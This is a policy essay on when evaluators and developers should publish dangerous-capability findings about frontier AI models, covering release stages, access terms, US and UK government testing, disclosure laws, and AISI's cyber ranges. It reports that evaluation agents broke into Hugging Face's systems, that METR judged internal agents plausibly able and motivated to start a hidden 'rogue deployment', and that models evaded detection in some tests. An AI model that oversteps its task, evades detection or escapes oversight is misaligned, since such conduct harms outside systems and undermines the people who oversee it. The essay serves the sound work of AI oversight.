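# When to Publish Dangerous-Capability Findings About AI Models: Before, At or After Release

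## What is being published, and the dates it can come before or after

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to make a biological weapon. The result is called a dangerous-capability finding, whether or not the model can do it. Companies that train large models run these tests on their own products, and governments and outside organisations now run them too. Whoever holds a finding has to choose when to tell the public, and people usually describe the choice as publishing before or after the model's release. That description is vague because most models go through more than one release, and "publish" can mean anything from a one-line warning to a technical report.

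An evaluator is a body that tests a model it did not build. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK science department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Among private evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Irregular is a security company that runs hacking tests. These evaluators mostly depend on developers for early access, which affects who may block publication.

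In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each had a goal that Irregular could verify, and nobody had planted a flaw for the model to find. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. That failure is also a finding, because anyone who runs a fully hardened system would want to know about it.

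Other tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's range The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The evaluator counts how many steps the model completes. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes it might still fail against a well-guarded company.

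### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

The version of a model that customers use has refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks to limit misuse. Evaluators often ask the developer to remove these safeguards, because a model's refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether it could have written it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the guardrails on a public product can hide the full extent of a model's ability. The kinds of access they list include a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, and the option of turning the filters off.

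A model's ability without safeguards matters because safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals), or a thief may copy the model. If the model is downloadable, users can strip the safeguards out. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI retrained its downloadable model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how bad the worst case was.

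A finding made with safeguards disabled does not describe what an ordinary customer can get from the model. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards when it ran GPT-6 Astra on a harder range, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect public deployment. The difference can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests. A headline can easily confuse what the model can do with what a member of the public can get it to do.

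### A model's dates, in order

Training produces saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, which can differ a good deal. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10, according to the news story *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Strictly, a finding applies only to the checkpoint that the evaluator tested.

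Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) describes an alignment evaluation that can block this step. Internal use can also begin well before the public hears anything. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the 7 April date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

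Evaluators may get access before, during or after these weeks. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the evaluators AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time allows better tests, but it also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the tested version differs more from the one customers will get.

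A limited release gives access only to selected users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to a consortium of technology companies and withheld it from everyone else. General release is the date on which the public can use the model through the developer's own service. A release can also be partly limited and partly general. OpenAI planned to put Astra on sale but at first keep its advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, so the public would get the model before it got the capability that the findings were about.

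Weight release is the date from which anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Many models' weights are never released, but some are released within days of the model itself. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

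If a developer keeps its model's weights private, somebody else's downloadable model will eventually match it. That date also matters, and the developer does not control it. The wait until then is the diffusion lag. For hacking ability, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Neither estimate covers biology. AISI also declined to predict that downloadable models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

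### What a developer can take back

After a general release, the model still runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can end access. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 widely and took it offline the same week to comply with a US export-control directive (Associated Press, 2026). Access was back by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Withdrawing a model prevents further use but doesn't undo what users have already done with it.

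Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot switch it off. People copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines, where nobody can monitor the use or restore the safeguards, so AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on faked audio and video, *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, coined the term "access ratchet" for the way that wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. A finding published a week after general release can still lead the developer to tighten the safeguards or pull the model, but if it is published a week after weight release, the developer can do very little, and only people defending their own systems can still act on it.

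### "Before release" for one invented model

Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron.

| Date | Event | Who can use Heron from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Checkpoint ready | The training team |
| 8 March | Internal use | The developer's staff |
| 22 March | Evaluator access | An outside evaluator as well, with safeguards off |
| 3 May | Limited release | Forty security teams |
| 1 June | General release | Anyone with an account, until the developer withdraws it |
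| 20 July | Weight release | Anyone, permanently |

In April the evaluator finds that Heron can take over a small company's network unaided, and it publishes the finding on 20 May. That is 12 days before general release and 61 days before weight release, but 17 days after the limited release and 73 days after the developer's staff began using Heron. An evaluator who had promised only to publish "before release" could wait until the middle of July and still claim to have kept the promise, by taking "release" to mean the weight release.

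The relevant dates change if the developer makes different choices. If it decides to keep the weights, 20 July no longer matters, and the date to watch is when a rival's downloadable model catches up. With a lag of 4 to 7 months from general release, that falls between the start of October and the start of January. If the developer kept training Heron through April and May, the evaluator's report describes a version of the model that no customer will use.

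### Private notice, public warning, full report

"Publish" can also mean three different things. A private notice goes only to the developer, a government or selected defenders. In a public warning, the evaluator or developer announces that a model has, or probably has, a dangerous capability, but leaves out anything that would help someone use it. A full report gives the methods, scores and test conditions so that outsiders can judge the claim. Someone who thinks a full report on Heron in April would be reckless might be happy with a warning then.

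GPT-6 Astra went through all of these. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The post included no scores and described no flaws. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, and testing by government agencies was still to come. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and gave some results. It added that Astra had found two unknown flaws during a test, and that it was reporting them privately to the software's maintainers. The model was out by 4 September, when Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) was published.

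AISI published its technical report on Astra on 1 December, more than twelve weeks after general release. Alongside the report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued a plainer warning to organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The public had received a warning about four weeks before the release, but had to wait until December for AISI's full account.

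Even a full report leaves out some details. Irregular published Astra's scores but described the flaws the model had found only in general terms, because some may still be present in systems people use. It reported the details privately to the affected parties.

### Danger before any release

All of this assumes that the danger begins when outsiders get the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that this assumption comes from ordinary products. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because the car harms people once they drive it. A powerful AI model can do harm without any customers. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model in secret, or the model may pursue unintended goals during training or in-house use. METR added that a developer can end the risk from internal use or public access by stopping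 that use, but once the weights exist somebody can steal them even if nobody runs the model again. On this view, one of the dates that matter is the day the checkpoint is ready. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but it wanted developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use.

When METR wrote this, its argument rested mostly on what could happen. By the summer of 2026, AI agents running a hacking evaluation for OpenAI had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This somewhat supports METR's argument, because the exposure came from testing, before any customer was involved. METR has also tried an assessment that was not tied to a launch. For its *Frontier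 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Greenblatt objects on more practical grounds to tying developers' duties to releases. Launches are already rushed and complicated. If staff must finish a safety report before a launch, they will do it at whatever quality the deadline allows, and safety researchers will lose time to the rush. Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use, so a duty at launch comes late and encourages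 people to treat everything earlier as safe. Such a duty also works poorly when a company has a model far stronger than any it sells. Greenblatt would prefer reports every quarter, or within about a month of a release, with an extra duty for much stronger models that a company has used internally for some time. The post is about developers, but an outside evaluator with five days of access before a launch faces the same time pressure.

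METR wants the tests done by the time a company starts using a model internally. Greenblatt would not require disclosure at that point, because the deadline would make the rush worse and companies would resist revealing models they have not launched. The two positions are compatible if testing and disclosure have separate dates, with tests done before staff use the model widely and reports due on a fixed schedule.

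Greenblatt concedes that reporting on a calendar has a weakness, because between reports everyone has to treat the last model's results as evidence about the next one. That works while abilities grow slowly and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover whatever the company might train in the following six months. GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly that margin can disappear. At the start of July 2026, GPT-5.6 was new enough that the US government was asking OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released Astra about two months later, in September. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Anyone relying on Sol's results that summer would have badly underrated Astra.

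## Who controls the publication date

The evaluator in the Heron example published on 20 May, and nobody stopped it. Real evaluators often have less freedom. They need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer can attach conditions. A government institute also answers to officials who can order it to wait. An evaluator therefore has to find out which publication dates are possible before choosing the best one. Ideally, it does this before testing starts, while it can still negotiate.

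### The terms of access

Developers have some good reasons to want a say in what outside testers publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who studies a model's filters learns how to get past them, and that some kinds of access let testers work out details of the model's design. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's knowledge to another. Charnock and colleagues discuss remedies including nondisclosure agreements and redacting sensitive details that the results don't depend on.

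How much control a review clause gives the developer depends on its wording. If the developer may only check the draft for errors and secrets, the review delays publication by some days and may remove some detail. If the draft needs the developer's approval, the developer can veto publication, or delay it until after the launch by not replying.

When METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, a condition it said did not apply to the other reports on its website. The disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI changed any conclusions, but it let readers take the approval clause into account, which they can't do when an evaluator has promised to keep its contract secret. An evaluator that can't get an approval clause removed can still ask for the right to disclose it.

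In a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, Britain's AISI promised to publish selected parts of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. This leaves the institute a lot of discretion and does not commit it to a date.

In the United States, CAISI works through agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let the government test models before and after public release, but a right to test does not by itself include a right to publish the results. The terms have also become harder for outsiders to check. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary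 in August to ask why CAISI had, according to press reports, removed documents about its testing agreements.

Evaluators have begun to write their own shared terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to do the assessment. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards to cut the time evaluators and developers spend negotiating. I expect them also to help small evaluators, which have little bargaining power a week before a launch but can point to a standard their peers follow.

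The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, describes outside testing more cautiously. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments complement a company's internal ones and that companies use them where appropriate. If the company decides when outside testing is appropriate, it can avoid an unwelcome report by never arranging the test.

### How testing time limits the choice

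A developer can also control the date by setting how long evaluators have to test the model. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from no access before release, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They find that evaluators given one to three weeks can often spot only the obvious problems and usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Evaluators with no early access have to use the commercial product, with its safeguards and usage limits in place.

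Suppose Heron's developer had opened access on 25 May, a week before general release on 1 June, under a contract that gave it two weeks to review the draft. If the evaluator tested for the full week and wrote its report overnight, it could publish on 15 June at the earliest. It would have needed access by 20 April to test for four weeks, allow the same review and publish on 1 June. With access on 25 May, the evaluator could not publish before release even if the developer vetoed nothing. An evaluator that wants to warn people before release should therefore negotiate as hard over the start date as over the review clause.

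Developers do pay for longer testing. Their staff have to supervise it, and it can hold up a release.

After general release, an evaluator can buy access like any other customer, without the conditions attached to early access. If the weights are public, it doesn't need the developer at all. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. Evaluators therefore have the most freedom to publish when the model is already out.

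### The dispute over contact with METR

Evaluators also rely on people inside the company to explain what they are testing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the Associated Press reported two conflicting explanations. OpenAI called it a breach of trust and said its investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

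The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something that company rules forbid. Deciding between them would require knowing what passed between Korbak and METR. Either way, a contract that protects only the evaluator is not enough. If employees aren't sure what they may say, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator may never learn that it has missed something. To protect employees too, the access agreement could name the staff who may answer questions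 and the subjects they may discuss.

### What the US government stopped in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put a new executive order on AI into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials behind the pause reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. As reported, the instruction stopped full public reports but did not rule out private notice of findings.

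The executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, moved some of the control to an intelligence official, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter from the Republican senator that describes the relevant parts of the order. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to run a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share those assessments with researchers, and even with the models' developers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

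CAISI did publish again. The news list of its parent body, NIST, includes three CAISI reports on models from after June, all about Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with AISI. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, about five weeks after the Journal's story. In practice, then, CAISI treated Chinese and American models differently, though it is less clear whether this was a formal rule.

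The June instruction may not explain the whole difference. CAISI's earlier reports on DeepSeek, in 2025 and spring 2026, were also about Chinese models. The joint pre-deployment test on NIST's list dates from before June 2025, when the agency was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Access may explain part of the pattern. CAISI can download a Chinese model without any obligation to its developer, while it tests unreleased American models under agreements with the companies. The pause may mostly have held back reports that CAISI hadn't yet published, which are hard for an outsider to count.

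Some findings about American models also became public through the comparisons. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks.

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

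CAISI ran the American models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Readers could learn a fair amount about how dangerous Mythos Preview was from a government report on a different company's model. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, which UK AISI and CAISI released six days later, gives averages for the strongest American models without naming them.

The reports on Chinese models had changed as well. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna complains in his letter that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. The GLM-5.2 report fits the complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking but has no section on censorship. So CAISI could not publish whatever it liked about Chinese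 models.

By November the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad given the reports on Chinese models. It also cites two former officials as saying that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that about six months before October the Commerce Secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to co-manage the agency. If that is right, White House officials helped run CAISI before the June pause.

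An agency can also lose control of its publication dates without being ordered to stop. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do. This is one person's recollection, but it describes an ordinary bureaucratic problem. An evaluator whose results need a superior's signature should ask what happens if the superior doesn't answer. One option is a rule that lets the evaluator publish after a fixed number of days unless someone objects in writing.

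### The framework that companies have read and the public has not

The June order also called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer much less and still take part. Even the full 30 days is tight, because the EU code's 20 business days take up about 28 calendar days, leaving two days to write and check a report.

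The administration finished the framework for this arrangement on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration generally left smaller developers and open-source developers out of those conversations. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released the text. By then more than 25 organisations from the political left and right had written to ask for it.

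The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government handed over 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance in them blacked out. Later that month, the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to hand over the key documents despite the agreement.

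The secrecy means private evaluators have to take a developer's word about a government review. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator in May that it can't approve publication because the government is still reviewing the model. The evaluator can't look up whether the framework covers the model, how long the review may last or whether it restricts what the developer says. The developer may not feel free to push back on the government either. The framework is voluntary on paper, but PBS reported that the administration had forced Anthropic in June to disable its newest models, so companies have reason to doubt that they can freely refuse a White House request.

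### American testers before British ones

In September the White House used this influence to change the order in which governments test models. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had typically tested models before their public release, so if the policy did cover every new frontier model, it must have been fairly new. By Kelly's count, Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI twice in a month.

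The request was ostensibly only about who goes first, but it matters for publication because AISI regularly publishes findings about American models, whereas CAISI's reports on models since June have all been about Chinese ones. If CAISI uses up the time before release and AISI starts afterwards, the public is unlikely to get a government finding about an American model before it launches, even if no official forbids publication.

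AISI still has access to American models under the arrangement. Its December report covered both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI disabled GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, which normally requires the developer's help. AISI can still publish detailed findings about the strongest American models, but its findings on GPT-6 Astra came well after the release.

### The arguments over secrecy

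According to the Journal, the June pause came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Publication could add to that danger, because a detailed report can point attackers to the model most worth stealing or jailbreaking. Public tests also become less useful, because developers can train their models on them, and a foreign government could learn from them what American agencies can detect. The NSA probably knows things about real attacks that would improve its tests but that it can't publish. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish, praises the NSA's expertise and names the theft of American AI technology as a risk.

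Budd's argument for publishing is mostly about competition. Open findings help other researchers build better tests, and CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American companies avoid them. If CAISI stops publishing, businesses lose advice from a source that isn't selling a product.

Other critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, argues that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness would have caught. The groups that asked for the framework add that secrecy favours the big companies that have already read it. Some people, however, think moving the agency closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

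I think there is a strong security case for keeping test questions, attack methods and unfixed flaws secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the framework secret. Knowing that a company must hand over a model 30 days before release, or which agency reviews it, doesn't help anyone break into a network. The exact threshold at which a model counts as dangerous is a harder case because a developer might aim just below it, but the government could redact the number and release the rest.

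Security concerns justify leaving details out of published findings more than they justify withholding the findings altogether. CAISI published Mythos Preview's score without revealing anything that would help an attacker use the model. The most sensitive tests may still belong in a classified process. But the officials who decide what is too sensitive to publish also have a political interest in how American AI companies look, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular case. A short public notice giving the test's date and a general reason for withholding the result would help with this and pose little risk to security.

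### What the law requires developers to publish

Laws on AI reporting also set some dates. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes, while the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. All three impose duties on developers, and none requires an outside evaluator to publish anything.

| | Status in December 2026 | What the developer owes around a release | Who receives it |
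|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A transparency report, before or at the same time as deployment | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A transparency report on similar terms | The public |
| EU Code of Practice | Open to signatories since 2025; the EU gained powers to enforce the underlying Act in August 2026 | A model report by the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed |

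SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports and state how far they involved outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

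The date depends on what counts as deployment. California defines it as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Heron's limited release to forty security teams on 3 May would probably count, because the teams were given the model to defend networks. The developer would then owe its report four weeks before general release. If it could argue that the teams were mainly evaluating Heron, it could wait until 1 June.

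California also requires some reports that the public doesn't see. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. This is close to the calendar-based reporting that Greenblatt favours, although the summaries go to an agency. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

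Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it now follows California's law closely. The main difference in timing is its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. A test showing that a model can take over a network doesn't usually count as an incident, because an incident means something has gone wrong. These short deadlines therefore do little to speed up the disclosure of dangerous-capability findings.

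Signatories to the EU's code have to provide more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the model report covers how the developer identified and reduced risks, how the model behaves and what external evaluations found. Signatories also have to report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is involved. The public gets only summaries of the model report, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk.

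Signatories to the code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who study a model after release and publish what they find, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. One rule is to respect the developer's disclosure policy, but that policy can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the finding, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. This is the closest thing in the three texts to a disclosure deadline that an evaluator can rely on. It doesn't cover testing before release, which the access agreement still governs.

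None of these rules guarantees the public any warning before a model is released. A developer can meet California's deadline by publishing its report on the morning of the launch, and the report will contain the developer's own description of what the outside evaluators did. If that description is too favorable, an evaluator still waiting for permission to publish can't correct it. An evaluator negotiating access should at least ask for the right to publish its own account on the day the developer's report comes out.

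## Whether a result is solid enough to publish

An evaluator with the right to publish before release still has to decide whether its result will hold up. Early results come from short tests of unfinished models, and errors in them can lead the evaluator to raise a false alarm or to reassure people about a model that deserved a warning.

If the developer keeps training after it hands over a checkpoint for testing, the results may overstate or understate the released model's abilities, because customers may get a stronger model or a more restricted one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that notable jumps in ability "do not always require new model releases". If the safeguards were off during testing, readers who miss that condition will overestimate what a customer can do. If the test included only a few attempts, the measured success rate could be too high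 or too low.

A model also looks safer than it is if the evaluator fails to draw out its full ability, which testers call weak elicitation. The evaluator supplies the instructions, software tools and token budget (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and a model with too little of any of these will fail at tasks it could have done. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task on its standard set of short hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it says this limit understates their abilities. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. Without the limit, it always solved the sixth too.

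Finally, the test itself may have a fault, such as a broken tool that makes a capable model fail or an unintended shortcut that lets a weaker one succeed. AISI found such a shortcut in Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and published the result anyway.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the range's protections, which include separate Windows systems for the corporate, management and research sides, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted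 internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one because it wanted to know whether a model could discover its own way through (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI gave the model only a goal, which was to take control of the research side's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password.

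| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The useful comparison would be with human attackers on the same network. Some news coverage instead compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that passing a test and building one are different tasks.

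The token budget also mattered here. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million cap on AISI's short tasks. An evaluator using that cap would very probably have reported that the model couldn't break in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures need the same caution, since AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Several conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on, and no real users. The network's small size gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in,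 so it could have helped or hindered them.

The fault was in the range's router. Zorz explains that the model could fake connections from inside the network and use them to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. It still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the model started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well the models move through a network, but much weaker evidence of how well they break into one from outside.

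According to Thesis9, AISI says readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' general ability, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the attack might have improved their performance. But it doesn't apply to the success rate, because GPT-6.2 Astra might have solved fewer than 12 of 12 with the router set up properly and Credential Guard switched on.

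The models' methods are also evidence, along with their successes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The router fault gave the models a better starting position, but it does not explain that research.

Irregular reached an apparently opposite conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, writing that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's network was hardened in that it followed many standard defensive practices. Irregular tested Astra against current commercial products, and it failed on the most difficult ones. Both results can be right, so a headline about whether Astra can attack "hardened targets" is only useful if it specifies what kind of hardened target.

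The word matters because OpenAI uses it to define its Critical rating. A model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal, even if it can't exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Zero Energy is good evidence on the high-level-goal test. Irregular's results bear more on the unknown-flaws test, and they are mixed.

Irregular also tested the models' ability to avoid detection, which Zero Energy left out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at nearly everything else. The largest jump between the two models was on Zero Energy's network, which had no human defenders, so that limitation is more serious than it might seem.

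### What the wait bought and cost

Constantin dates AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI published on 1 December, 18 days after the testing ended and 14 days after the release.

For GPT-6 Astra, the delay after release was far longer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI had begun to open access that day, so the public had the model for 89 days before AISI published. The delay between test and publication is harder to establish. AISI says it built its harder ranges after reporting on Mythos Preview in April, and five months from April is September, so it probably ran GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy after the public had the model. If so, it held the result for 89 days at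 most, and possibly for less than three weeks if it tested both Astra models in November.

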